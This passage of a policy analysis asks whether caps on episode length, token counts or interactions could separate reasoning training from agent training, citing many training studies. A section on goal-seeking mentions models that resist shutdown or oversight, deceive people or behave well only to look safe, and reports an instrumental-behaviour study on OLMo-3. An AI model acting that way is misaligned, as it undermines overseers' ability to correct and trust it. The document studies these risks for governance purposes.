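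Developers would have little trouble filling in the form. SWIFT's *Multi-turn Training*, the documentation for another training library, lists the maximum response length and the maximum number of turns as separate reasons to stop an episode. The library verl loads the available tools into a single registry when training starts. Twinkle's *Multi-Turn Rollout* describes software that returns each finished episode with its number of turns and the reason it stopped, so an inspector could compare the declared maximum with the actual number of turns. Only the share of outside text would need to be calculated from the logs.

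Numbers are also better than labels. Wang and Ammanabrolu complain that some papers call training "multi-turn" when the model answers a single question with help from tools, while others reserve the term for extended interaction. Even honest developers would therefore be inconsistent about ticking a box marked "multi-turn."

The experiments also suggest what a limit might do. With 10 tool calls and 3,000 tokens, training did not improve the software agent. With 25 calls and 4,000 tokens, its success rate reached 18%, close to the 22% it reached at the most generous setting. A cap of ten interactions might therefore have stopped this agent from learning to repair software, without affecting the mathematics run. A regulator limiting tokens instead would have had to set the threshold below 4,000 to get the same effect, which would rule out most long reasoning. However, the experiment changed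 both limits together, so it is unclear which one held the agent back. Ten interactions would also be enough to learn easier tasks. On the four-step quests, a model trained with a limit of eight steps succeeded 73% of the time.

### Who decides what counts as an action

Osogami lets developers and deployers define both the actions and how to count them. He expects them to choose definitions that let agents do useful work, and sees a safety benefit in making them spell out everything an agent may do. But a cap gives developers a reason to define actions broadly. For example, the developer of a software agent could replace separate tools for editing, testing and searching with one "repair" tool that does all three. The agent would then do the same work with a third as many counted actions.

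A regulator could limit that choice by defining the unit in law. The form above counts each time something outside the model replies, whatever the developer calls an action. But no definition of a reply settles how to treat calculators, proof checkers and scripts that perform many operations in one call. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes "autonomy certificates", which a third party would issue to describe how an agent behaves. The same body could at least examine these difficult cases and check how a developer had divided up its tools.

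Osogami is stricter about agents with very broad powers. He says an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe. Taken literally, this would exclude many of today's software agents, because they use a terminal, which accepts any command the user has permission to run. Their developers would have to replace the terminal with a limited set of commands, or show that the sandbox made every possible command safe. Showing that a sandbox does this is much easier in training than in a customer's live system.

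### Ten searches and ten payments

An agent that makes ten web searches has the same interaction count as one that makes ten payments, but searches mostly return information, while payments move money the owner may never recover. A single cap on interactions would be too strict for the agent that searches or too loose for the one that makes payments.

Osogami proposes separate limits for different types of agent, with particular attention to those that can use high-impact software, such as the controls of physical devices. For example, a regulator could allow an agent hundreds of searches but no unsupervised payments. OpenAI's paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* discusses similar controls. A deployer can require explicit approval before an agent acts, and a user can decline to let it buy things.

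In training, the payments are usually simulated. One of the tasks in Cheng and colleagues' experiments is an imitation online shop, where a model can practise buying without spending money. The regulator would be concerned that the model was learning to make purchases on its own. It couldn't tell this from the interaction count, but it could from the list of tools if the list described what each tool would do outside the sandbox. It would then have to decide how many searches equal one payment, or set a separate cap for each kind of tool. Either way, it would need to judge how powerful each tool is, which is harder to audit than a count of turns.

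## The case against any length limit, and whether reasoning training carries over to agents

The cases for token thresholds and action limits both depend on the assumption that agentic episodes are what make a model a capable agent. People who hold the third position reject this assumption. They think a model trained to reason well in single answers already has most of what an agent needs, and that a developer can add the rest with little extra work. If they are right, then even if inspectors could tell reasoning episodes from agentic ones without error, a limit on agentic episodes would restrict the less important part of training.

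The case against any length limit holds only if reasoning training supplies most of the ability and the remaining step is small or unusual enough to escape the limit. If a model still needed a huge amount of multi-turn practice after learning to reason, a limit on that practice would work well.

"What an agent needs" can mean skills, such as finding a bug, planning a repair and noticing a mistake, or goal-seeking tendencies, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown when that would help with a task. A model could have the skills to finish a forty-step repair when asked, without any tendency to do more. A regulator has reason to care about skills because anyone who has the model can use them. Cohen and colleagues fear an agent that removes threats to its own reward, so tendencies matter more to their argument. If reasoning training gives a model only the skills, a limit on agentic training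 might still prevent some of the dangerous tendencies.

### Turning a reasoning model into an agent

The most direct evidence on skills comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Base, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and trained it to repair software without letting it act as an agent. A fixed program split each repair into separate questions. The model first had to identify the files that contained the bug, then received the full text of those files and wrote an edit. In a second role, it wrote a test that should fail before the repair and pass afterwards. The model answered each question in one response.

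The model first went through mid-training, in which it learned to predict about 150 billion tokens of text, mostly based on GitHub issues and code changes. It then learned to imitate long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Finally, it practised the editing questions with reinforcement learning, earning a reward of 1 if its patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise. The model never read the test results, so every episode was a reasoning episode. Its responses grew longer as its success rate rose.

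Yang and colleagues then turned the model into an agent through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example text and receives no reward. The examples were 5,016 recordings of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing software step by step. The resulting agent, allowed up to 100 turns, solved 48.6% of the 500 real GitHub issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark on the first attempt.

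No stage of this process rewarded the model for an agentic episode. The developers could therefore have built the agent without breaking a legal cap on interactions per reinforcement learning episode, since the count would have been zero throughout. A regulator could extend the cap to recordings, which contain many turns. Making recordings requires a capable agent, so a cap that applied to every developer might eventually cut off the supply of new ones. It would not affect recordings that are already public, including the ones Yang and colleagues used.

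To measure how much the earlier training had helped, Yang and colleagues trained four versions of the model on the same recordings: the original and the versions from the end of each of the three stages. The original needed the full set, about 400 million tokens, to reach its best score. The version with reinforcement learning matched that score after about 8 million tokens, or 100 recordings, so the earlier training had cut the need for agent examples about fiftyfold.

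The difference in final ability was smaller. Yang and colleagues ran each version three times on the 500 issues and counted successes after the agent's first fix, before it reran the tests, and again when it had finished.

| Version, after all 5,016 recordings | Solved by the first fix | Added later | Total out of 1,500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 484 | 94 | 578 (39%) |
| After all three stages | 605 | 113 | 718 (48%) |

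So the original model still became a fairly good agent without special reasoning training from Yang and colleagues. Of the 140 extra successes, 121 came from better first fixes, the skill the model had practised in single-turn training. The other 19 came after the first fix, when the agent could run tests and revise its work. Among attempts that the first fix left unsolved, the share solved later rose from about 9% to about 13%. Yang and colleagues call this measure coarse, because the later turns also include writing tests.

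Longer reasoning may also have helped the agent keep working. The original model gained little from extra turns after about 50, the mid-trained version after about 60, and the version that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 after about 70. The version trained with reinforcement learning kept improving beyond that.

However, the study supports a weaker claim than "reasoning training makes agents". After training on 200 recordings, the mid-trained version performed about as well as the versions with reasoning training. Much of the benefit therefore came from mid-training on text about software, which no limit on reinforcement learning episodes would affect. The mid-training data also included 20 billion tokens of synthetic text showing reasoning and agentic interaction, which the developers used four times, so it made up 80 billion of the 150 billion tokens. Some of the agent's skill may have come from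 these agent examples.

Without fine-tuning on recordings, the model was a worse agent after reinforcement learning than just before it. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had adapted too closely to the fixed question format. Single-turn training had made the model easier to turn into an agent, but it still needed examples of how an agent works.

### Single answers that improve other single answers

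SWE-RL, a system trained to write a complete patch in one pass, can look like similar evidence. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO for 1,600 steps, each covering 32 problems with 16 responses to each. The prompt contained the bug report and the relevant files. The reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's patch resembled the one that human developers had accepted, or −1 if the response was badly formatted. Calculating the reward didn't require running the code.

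The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified inside a fixed pipeline. The pipeline prompted it to find the relevant files, generated 500 candidate patches for each problem, and used tests to choose one. The surrounding software controlled each step, so the 41.0% measures how well the model answers questions about software and is little evidence of whether it could run a repair by itself.

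The study does show skills transferring from one kind of task to another. The reinforcement learning covered only patch writing, but the model could also find relevant files and write tests when the pipeline prompted it to. It improved at mathematics, general language understanding and three kinds of coding task outside its training. A comparison model trained by imitation got worse on these tasks on average. If single-turn training on patches can improve a model's mathematics, it could plausibly also improve the individual steps of an agent's work.

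### How better steps add up

Small improvements in individual steps can make a large difference to a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is:

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Halving the error rate, to 99.5% accuracy, doubles that length to about 138 steps. Reasoning training that made each step slightly more reliable could therefore produce a much better agent without any agentic episodes.

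The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same from the first step to the last. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports an experiment that gives reason to doubt this. Researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on four-step tasks. It learned to complete these perfectly, but solved only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step tasks.

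The researchers also measured how often the model chose the right next action when all the earlier actions had been correct. Beyond the fourth step, its accuracy was 68.8% on eight-step tasks and 50.4% on sixteen-step tasks. Four steps at 68.8% give a success rate of 0.688⁴, or about 22%, close to the 25% the model achieved. Twelve steps at 50.4% give about 0.03%. The model had become very reliable on the steps it practised but not on later ones, which is evidence against the idea that a model can learn short tasks and simply repeat the skill for longer.

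Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging evidence for that idea in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They built tasks that had the same rules and required the same kind of reasoning, but differed in the number of actions. Increasing the number of actions was enough to make reinforcement learning severely unstable. Successful sequences were harder to find, and it was harder to identify which actions had led to success. Shortening the tasks made training more stable, and the resulting models also did better on longer versions.

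A plain-language summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two ways to shorten a task. Developers can divide the goal into subgoals, or give the agent larger actions that each replace several small ones. For example, an agent filling forty Sudoku cells needs forty actions if each action fills one cell, but ten if each fills four. Both methods worked on Sudoku, a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour, and web navigation.

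According to labindex's *horizon length*, an index entry on the study, Kim and colleagues also used Qwen3-1.7B as their main model. Model size therefore probably doesn't explain why their agents handled longer tasks and the four-step model mostly failed. The tasks and training methods differed. Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning, while the four-step model learned from examples.

The findings of Kim and colleagues are more worrying for a regulator. A cap on interactions would push developers towards shorter episodes, which they may already prefer because training is more stable. If the resulting agents can handle longer tasks, the cap would hinder developers little. Developers could also lower the interaction count by using larger actions, such as the single "repair" tool described earlier.

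### What an agent learns by acting

If reasoning supplied everything an agent needed, more time to think should help it about as much as more chances to act. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemma 3 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The agent worked on WebArena, a benchmark that includes copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites.

Writing a short chain of thought before each action raised the share of test tasks the agent completed from about 15%, when it wrote no reasoning, to about 24%.

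More reasoning on top of that helped much less. Shen and colleagues tried two methods separately: telling the agent to think again before each action, and sampling several possible actions and taking the most common one. Each added less than three percentage points to the agent's success rate. They got a larger improvement by asking the agent to check again after it declared the task finished, which could lead it to take more actions on the website. That raised its success rate to at least 28% for a similar amount of computation.

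Agent tasks differ from reasoning problems because the agent can gather new information. An agent booking a hotel can think for a long time about the one hotel on its screen, but it won't learn about a better one until it opens another page. A mathematics problem usually contains everything the model needs, so reasoning training gives it little practice at deciding when to stop thinking and look for more information.

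Shen and colleagues also trained separate agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps per episode, teaching the model to repeat the choices made in successful episodes. The agent with a limit of 5 learned quickly but later got worse, and in testing it often stopped too early, though it was allowed up to 30 steps. The agent with a limit of 20 learned slowly and at first treated trying random links as a good strategy. The longer limit helped on complicated websites but made little difference on simpler ones.

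The agents got better at web tasks during training while writing slightly fewer tokens per action. This is evidence that reasoning training doesn't fully carry over to agents, since practice at acting improved a skill that the length of their reasoning doesn't seem to reflect.

In a larger experiment, Shen and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 30 during training. The resulting agent completed 64.8% of tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real websites, compared with 55.8% for the untrained model. Training with a fixed limit of 10 gave 59.1%. Training with a limit of 30 from the start gave 45.2%, which was worse than the untrained model.

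In one task, the agent had to find an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and fifty reviews, then report the baking temperature. Early in training, it tended to keep trying the first recipe it found. After the limit rose, it learned to return to the list and try another recipe when one had no baking temperature. But when told to find a software project from 2022, it still submitted one from 2021 after noting that the year was wrong. Shen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning at each step could reduce such errors.

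### Where longer episodes stop helping

If acting teaches something that reasoning doesn't, a limit on interactions should hold agents back. The evidence suggests that a limit does hold them back, but only when it is low for the task and the model.

In *Elastic Horizon*, a small model stopped improving on AppWorld once the limit reached about 30 interactions. The paper also shows how much the right limit depends on the task. The table gives average success rates with fixed limits of 15 and 50 interactions. The second benchmark, BFCL, tests whether a model can make the right calls to outside software over several turns.

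| Model and benchmark | Limit of 15 | Limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, AppWorld | 21.5% | 31.1% |
| 14 billion parameters, AppWorld | 56.6% | 65.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, BFCL | 66.9% | 60.4% |
| 14 billion parameters, BFCL | 68.8% | 64.1% |

The higher limit helped both models on AppWorld and hurt both on BFCL. On AppWorld, the larger model with 15 interactions did far better than the smaller model with 50. A legal cap of 15 would have reduced the larger model's score there, but a developer using the smaller model could more than make up for the cap by switching to the larger one. This supports the case against length limits, because much of an agent's ability comes from the model that agent training starts from.

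On the other hand, the 7-billion-parameter model completed only 2.1% of AppWorld tasks before agent training, and the best version after training completed 39.5%. The experiment did not include a version trained on long reasoning, so it can't show how much of the increase such training could have produced.

That best version used a limit that changed during training. The software found the length within which 90% of recent successful episodes had finished, added ten interactions to set a target, and moved the current limit a tenth of the way towards it. If 90% of successful episodes finished within 20 interactions, the target would be 30, and a current limit of 50 would fall to 48. Developers who use this method will often choose a limit well below the maximum for their own reasons, so a legal cap above that level would not affect them.

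Agents that learn by imitation show a similar pattern. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on recordings of a stronger model using a computer terminal. They trained a separate agent for each of four cutoffs, keeping only about the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each recording. They then gave every agent eight attempts at each task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark.

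| Recording cut off at | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 78 | 24 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 tokens | 97 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 tokens | 111 | 29 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 tokens | 110 | 26 | 51 hours |

Training on longer recordings improved the agent up to 12,000 tokens, after which the gains levelled off. The agent trained on the shortest recordings could still solve 24 tasks, compared with 29 for the best agent. A strict token threshold on this kind of training would have made the agent less reliable, but it could still have done most of the same tasks. These agents were trained by imitation, so a threshold might affect reinforcement learning differently.

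The clearest example of a token limit doing serious damage is *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trained an agent to carry out long web searches and compared context budgets of 128,000 and 64,000 tokens. With the smaller budget, the share of attempts that ended in a valid answer fell from 99.88% to 66.97%. Many training episodes hit the limit, and the agent then began writing less and using its tools less. Some of the fall reflects searches that needed more than 64,000 tokens to finish, whatever the agent had learned.

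These results don't support the strongest version of the third position, that agentic training hardly matters. But they suggest that a regulator would struggle to choose a single cap, because it has to be low enough to affect capable models, and the level at which it starts to affect them varies with the benchmark, the model and the training method.

### Whether goal-seeking carries over

Most of the evidence above concerns skills. The argument about tendencies begins with instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can give an agent the same reasons to acquire resources, deceive people or resist oversight. A model trained to solve mathematics problems in a sense has the goal of getting the right answer. It might therefore learn to favour whatever helps it reach goals, and carry that habit into work as an agent.

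Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson looked for this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), using OLMo-3, a language model with saved versions from different points in its training. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer, and measured how often each version expressed instrumental behaviour.

The rate was 25.0% before this reinforcement learning began, rose to 46.1% near step 200, and fell to 11.8% by the end. A researcher would conclude that the training had nearly doubled the behaviour if they compared the start only with step 200, or that it had cut the behaviour by more than half if they tested only the start and the end. Preliminary results for a 32-billion-parameter version also showed a fall, from 35.53% to 22.37%, but they covered only the start and the end.

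This is fairly weak evidence against the simple claim that more reasoning training means more goal-seeking, because it comes from one family of models and measures what they express in tests. A model could express less instrumental behaviour because it has less of the tendency, or because it has learned to give more acceptable answers. Carlsmith's worry about models that behave well to look safe also applies here.

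The early rise also matters for policy because a developer might stop training near the peak, perhaps to save money, and release a model that expresses the behaviour much more often than the final version would. A limit on episode length wouldn't affect this, because step 200 refers to the number of updates the model has received, regardless of how long its answers are.

Agentic training does seem to affect at least one tendency, how long an agent persists. Dang and colleagues found that agents trained on the shortest recordings tended to give up too soon, while those trained on the longest ones often carried on when they no longer needed to. Shen and colleagues saw the same early stopping in the web agent trained with a limit of 5 steps. Persistence is much milder than resisting shutdown, and a useful agent needs some of it. But the results show that the length of training episodes can affect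 how an agent behaves as well as what it can do. Defenders of a limit could therefore argue that it would discourage persistence even if it failed to keep agents from gaining skills.

### A limit that ignores the type of episode

Someone who thinks reasoning training supplies most of an agent's skill could conclude that governments should limit large training runs of every kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement in 2025 that takes this approach. Under the draft, governments would monitor training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴. The same limits would apply whether a model is trained to write proofs or to repair software over forty turns.

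The draft would restrict large-scale reasoning training. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. Meta reports about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, 38 times the maximum.

*Kimi-Dev* shows why a limit on computation might be aimed at the base model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, mid-training on 150 billion tokens took about 6.5 × 10²² operations, enough on its own to require monitoring. Training on the agent recordings took only about 1.7 × 10²⁰, nearly 60 times below the monitoring threshold. A regulator who looked at that last step separately would see a tiny training run, even though that step taught the model to work as an agent.

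A compute limit avoids the need to tell one type of episode from another, but it doesn't meet Aguirre's aim of leaving room for very capable tools. Under the MIRI draft, developers could still train small reasoning models, but showing that a large one never acted on anything outside its own text wouldn't exempt it from the limit. Whether that restriction is reasonable depends partly on how much of an agent's ability comes from reasoning training.

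### An experiment that could settle the question

None of the studies above compares single-turn and multi-turn reinforcement learning using the same starting model and amount of computation. Such a comparison would address the disagreement much more clearly than another benchmark score for a finished agent.

Researchers could start with one base model whose training data contained as few agent transcripts as possible, to avoid the uncertainty in *Kimi-Dev*. They would make three copies and leave one unchanged. They would train the second to repair each bug with a single answer, given the relevant files in the prompt, and the third to repair the same bugs over many turns, using a terminal. Both trained copies would receive the same reward for a patch that passed the tests.

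Training the two copies should use equal amounts of computation, including the computation for reading the terminal's output. Matching only the number of episodes would be unfair, since one episode might contain 5,000 tokens and another 100,000. The researchers would also need to repeat each run, because reinforcement learning on long tasks can be unstable.

All three copies would then take the same agent tests, with the same tools and limits. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists separating a model's contribution from that of its surrounding software as an unresolved problem. Using identical software for every copy would at least keep differences in software out of the comparison. Some test tasks should be much longer than anything in training, so the researchers could see whether the skills extend to them.

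Carry-over could then have a simple definition. If B is the success rate of the unchanged model, S is the rate after single-turn training and M is the rate after multi-turn training, then:

carry-over = (S − B) / (M − B)

Suppose the unchanged model solves 20% of the tasks and the multi-turn model solves 50%. If the single-turn model solves 45%, carry-over is 25/30, or about 83%, and a ban on multi-turn training would achieve little. If it solves 25%, carry-over is 5/30, or about 17%, and the ban would prevent most of the improvement. The formula only makes sense if multi-turn training improves the model.

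The researchers should repeat the tests after giving each copy no agent recordings, then 100, then several thousand. *Kimi-Dev* suggests that the number of recordings could change the answer a great deal. If carry-over is low with no recordings and high with 100, a regulator would have to control recordings as well as reinforcement learning. For the full set of recordings, Yang and colleagues give rough values of 39% for B and 48% for S, although their S includes the effect of mid-training. They give no value for M.

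Researchers could also test the same three models for instrumental behaviour. They would need to test many saved versions from each run, because the rate in OLMo-3 rose and fell sharply. Skills might carry over almost completely while tendencies did not. In that case, a limit on agentic training would do little to stop people from building capable agents, but it could still make those agents less likely to pursue goals that nobody gave them.

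## Whether token counts separate reasoning from agent training

A regulator could test a token threshold without waiting for that experiment. Developers have already published the lengths of many episodes, so the regulator could choose a threshold and see which training runs fall on each side. A useful threshold would have reasoning episodes below it and agentic episodes above it.

The survey by Zhang gives typical token counts for both kinds of task. Grade-school arithmetic takes 200 to 800 tokens, the harder problems in the MATH benchmark take 1,000 to 5,000, and competition mathematics takes 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Agents that do household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld) or buy products in an imitation online shop (WebShop) take 5,000 to 30,000 tokens over 5 to 20 turns. WebArena agents take 30,000 to 100,000, software repair takes 100,000 or more, and agents that operate a desktop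 computer take 200,000 to a million.

On these figures, a 20,000-token episode could be an attempt to solve a hard algebra problem or to heat an apple and put it on a side table. Only the longest agent episodes are clearly longer than episodes of competition mathematics.

The ranges are round numbers, and Zhang doesn't give a source for each. He also gives two more specific figures, which need some care. One is that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025, but this is a test result, so it doesn't show how long training episodes were. The figure may well describe a later version of the model, too, because the competition took place in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek first released R1.

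The other figure is for software repair, where agents in one set-up supposedly averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang credits this figure to a paper on a training system called RAGEN, which he otherwise cites for agents that fall into repetitive behaviour. Both numbers look more like limits than averages, since developers often set limits at powers of two, and 64 and 131,072 are powers of two. Golubev and colleagues set their token limit at about 131,000.

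### Lengths in published runs

Training caps are a better test of a threshold than typical lengths, because an inspector can read them in the configuration before training starts. Some agents are trained under very low caps. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on ALFWorld with at most 50 turns and 512 tokens per response, so the model could write no more than 25,600 tokens in an episode. On WebShop, the cap was 15 turns of 512 tokens, or 7,680 in all. A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 94.6% of ALFWorld's household tasks after training, compared with 12.8% for the same model with a standard agent prompt and no training.

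At the other extreme, *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on shopping, software repair, web research and machine-learning tasks. It allowed 30 to 42 actions per episode, depending on the task, and up to 8,192 tokens per response. A software repair episode of 40 actions could therefore contain up to 327,680 tokens written by the model. The average was probably much lower, since the run produced about 24 responses per episode.

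Measurements from finished agents fall between these extremes. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports that software-repair agents with 4 billion parameters used 26,800 to 29,800 tokens per issue after reinforcement learning. Agents of the same size took 66 to 74 steps per issue after fine-tuning on recordings. The agent in *SHERLOC* (2026), which locates the code responsible for a bug, averaged 4.7 turns, and its token use rose from 21,300 on the easiest issues to 35,100 on the hardest.

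The table puts these figures beside those from runs described earlier. "Written" means that the figure covers only the model's own text.

| Task | Turns | Tokens | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 32,768, later 65,536 | training cap | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | about 23,000 | test average | Zhang |
| Software repair | up to 40 tool calls | about 6,000 | training cap | Wang and Ammanabrolu |
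| Online shopping | up to 15 | 7,680 written | training cap | Liang and colleagues |
| Household chores | up to 50 | 25,600 written | training cap | Liang and colleagues |
| Locating a bug | 4.7 on average | 21,300 to 35,100 | test averages | *SHERLOC* |
| Software repair | 66 to 74 before reinforcement learning | 26,800 to 29,800 | averages after training | *SWE-TRACE* |
| Software repair | up to 60 | 65,536 of context | training cap | *Training the Whole Agent* |
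| Web search | many | 64,000 or 128,000 of context | training cap | *LexiHorizon* |
| Software repair | 40, later 80 | about 65,000, later 131,000 | training cap | Golubev and colleagues |
| Software repair with saved notes | up to 40 | 327,680 written | training cap | Luo and colleagues |

DeepSeek's model averaged about 23,000 tokens on a competition problem, close to the roughly 27,000 to 30,000 that the *SWE-TRACE* agents averaged on a software repair. These figures come from different models, so the exact gap means little. But a regulator who looked only at average length would struggle to tell which model had repaired the software.

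### Which tokens to count

The table mixes different counts because developers report different ones. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) adds up the tokens a model writes over all its calls in a run. *TraceLite* (2026), a paper on shortening what software agents have to read, reports output tokens and cumulative input tokens separately, along with the number of steps.

Cumulative input grows quickly because an agent's software usually sends the history back to the model at every turn. Suppose a repair begins with a 1,000-token bug report. In each of 40 turns, the model writes 400 tokens and the terminal returns 600, so the history grows by 1,000 tokens a turn. The model reads 1,000 tokens on its first call, 2,000 on its second and 40,000 on its last:

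cumulative input = 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1,000 × (40 × 41) / 2 = 820,000

A model that answers a 500-token mathematics problem reads the problem once.

| | 30,000-token proof | 40-turn repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model writes | 30,000 | 16,000 |
| Full transcript | 30,500 | 41,000 |
| Cumulative input | 500 | 820,000 |

The proof is almost twice as long as the repair if the regulator counts only the tokens the model writes. The repair is somewhat longer if the regulator counts the whole transcript, and 1,640 times longer if the regulator counts cumulative input. Regulators applying a law that limits "tokens per episode" without defining the count could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same two runs.

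Cumulative input seems the best of the three for finding agents. It would identify even the small software agent that Wang and Ammanabrolu trained. If that agent's 6,000 tokens accumulate evenly over 40 calls, each call adds 150, and the total input is about 123,000. Liang and colleagues allow prompts of up to 2,048 tokens on household tasks and 4,096 on shopping tasks, which puts the maximum total input at 102,400 and 61,440 tokens, respectively.

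But this count works mainly because it rises with the number of calls, which the inspector could count directly. Counting calls would also avoid some errors. A model that answers one question about a 100,000-token contract has more input than the shopping agent, although it never acts. Developers can also reduce cumulative input by showing an agent less of its history, and Liang and colleagues already give their agents only the most recent observations and actions.

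Luo and colleagues go further by clearing the conversation when the context fills up, after the software has asked the model to save its working state in a file. In one published example, an agent repairing a web-scraping library saved its notes at round 18, read them back at round 19 and finished at round 30. The longest prompt allowed was 30,720 tokens, so the model never worked with more than 38,912 tokens at once, including its response. Yet training raised its average success rate across the four kinds of task from 17.4% to 54.4%. Under a threshold on context length, this agent's episodes would count as much shorter than those of DeepSeek's mathematics model at its later cap, but under a threshold on everything written in the episode, they might count as five times longer.

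### Trying three thresholds

For a single threshold L to sort every run correctly, it would have to satisfy:

longest reasoning cap ≤ L < shortest agent cap

In the runs above, the longest reasoning cap is 65,536 tokens and the shortest agent cap is about 6,000, so no limit L separates the two. Any limit would misclassify some of these runs, and the regulator has to choose which errors to accept.

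The next table applies three thresholds to the training caps. A run is over a threshold if its settings allow a longer episode at any stage. For the agents trained by Liang and colleagues, episode length includes only the tokens the model writes.

| Threshold | Reasoning training caught by mistake | Agent training missed |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | DeepSeek's mathematics run | Wang and Ammanabrolu's software agent; the shopping agent |
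| 32,000 tokens | DeepSeek's mathematics run | Wang and Ammanabrolu's software agent; the shopping agent; the household agent |
| 100,000 tokens | none | Wang and Ammanabrolu's software agent; the shopping agent; the household agent; the 60-turn software agents in *Training the Whole Agent*; the web-search agent with 64,000 tokens |

A threshold of 8,000 tokens covers most of the agents, but it also covers all competition mathematics, since Zhang's range for it starts at 10,000. Reasoning training would be limited to easier problems. Two agents fall below the threshold. One of them, the shopping agent, is only 320 tokens short and would exceed the threshold if the count included the text of the web pages it reads.

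A limit of 32,000 tokens would also misclassify DeepSeek's run, which began with a cap just above that, at 32,768. A limit of 32,768 would have allowed the first 8,200 steps of the run and forbidden the rest. The household agent, with its 50 turns, is now well under either limit.

A threshold of 100,000 tokens permits the whole mathematics run. It still covers the second stage of Golubev and colleagues' run and the web-search agent with 128,000 tokens. It also covers Luo and colleagues' agents if the regulator counts all the tokens they may write, but not if the regulator measures context length. Of the three thresholds, this one is the most attractive to anyone who wants to protect reasoning research, but it is the weakest control on agents because it misses five of the training set-ups in the table and all of Zhang's range for WebArena.

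### Whether the missed agents matter

A defender of the high threshold could say that the agents it misses are not dangerous, such as a small model that heats apples in a text simulation. Cohen and colleagues were worried about very capable systems that plan far ahead. If dangerous agents need long episodes, a threshold that ignores short episodes would still catch those agents.

Software agents have been taking more steps. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes an early system, built on GPT-4 Turbo, that averaged 14.71 turns on the tasks it solved and finished three-quarters of them within 18. The 30-billion-parameter *SWE-TRACE* agents averaged 69 to 77 steps after fine-tuning. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark where a user reviews the agent's work and asks for changes, one of the longest sessions took more than 1,000 agent steps. At even 100 tokens a step, that session would exceed the high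 line. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the last figure is an extreme case, but it supports the view that the most ambitious agent work is long.

However, agents can do long tasks in use without training on equally long episodes, as the 60-turn agents in *Training the Whole Agent* showed. Some fairly capable agents don't need 100,000 tokens even in use. The better 30-billion-parameter agent in *SWE-TRACE* resolved 59.2% of its test issues and generated 26.3 million tokens in total. If that total covers 500 issues, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the agent averaged about 53,000 tokens per issue.

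The high limit would probably catch some of the most worrying training, but a developer could train a useful software agent without exceeding it. A regulator concerned mainly with agents trained on the longest episodes might accept that, but one who wants to forbid general autonomous agents while allowing tools can't, because the limit would allow a 60-turn software agent as well as a mathematics model.

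### How much room is left

The 100,000-token limit allows DeepSeek's run, but it is only about one and a half times the run's 65,536-token cap. DeepSeek doubled its cap once during the run, and doubling it again would bring it to 131,072 tokens, the same length as Golubev and colleagues' later software episodes. No token threshold could then allow the mathematics and forbid the software repair.

Reasoning episodes may not keep getting longer, since their length depends on how developers train. But a law also has to work for future training runs, and developers who find that models give better answers with more tokens have a good reason to raise their cap on episode length.

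The regulator could raise the threshold too. A threshold of 150,000 tokens would again allow a mathematics run with a doubled cap, but it would also allow Golubev and colleagues' run and the web-search agent with 128,000 tokens. Only the agents of Luo and colleagues would still exceed it, and only if the regulator counted everything they were allowed to write.

Agentic episodes may also get longer, which would keep the longest ones above those in mathematics. That wouldn't help a threshold catch short agentic episodes. A model can learn household chores in episodes of no more than 25,600 tokens, and these fall further below the threshold each time it is raised to allow longer reasoning.

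### Limiting each response instead

A rule could instead limit the length of each response without limiting the episode. This may seem natural because training software already has a setting for maximum response length. The response is the whole episode in a reasoning run, but it may be only a single turn for an agent.

In Zhang's software example, 131,072 tokens spread over 64 turns average 2,048 a turn, including some text from the environment. DeepSeek's mathematics model could write 65,536 tokens in its only turn, 32 times as many. The next table compares the training caps in the same way, dividing each episode's token limit by the maximum number of turns except where the developer set a limit on each response.

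| Run | Tokens per turn | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's mathematics | up to 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Luo and colleagues' software agent | up to 8,192 | up to 327,680 written |
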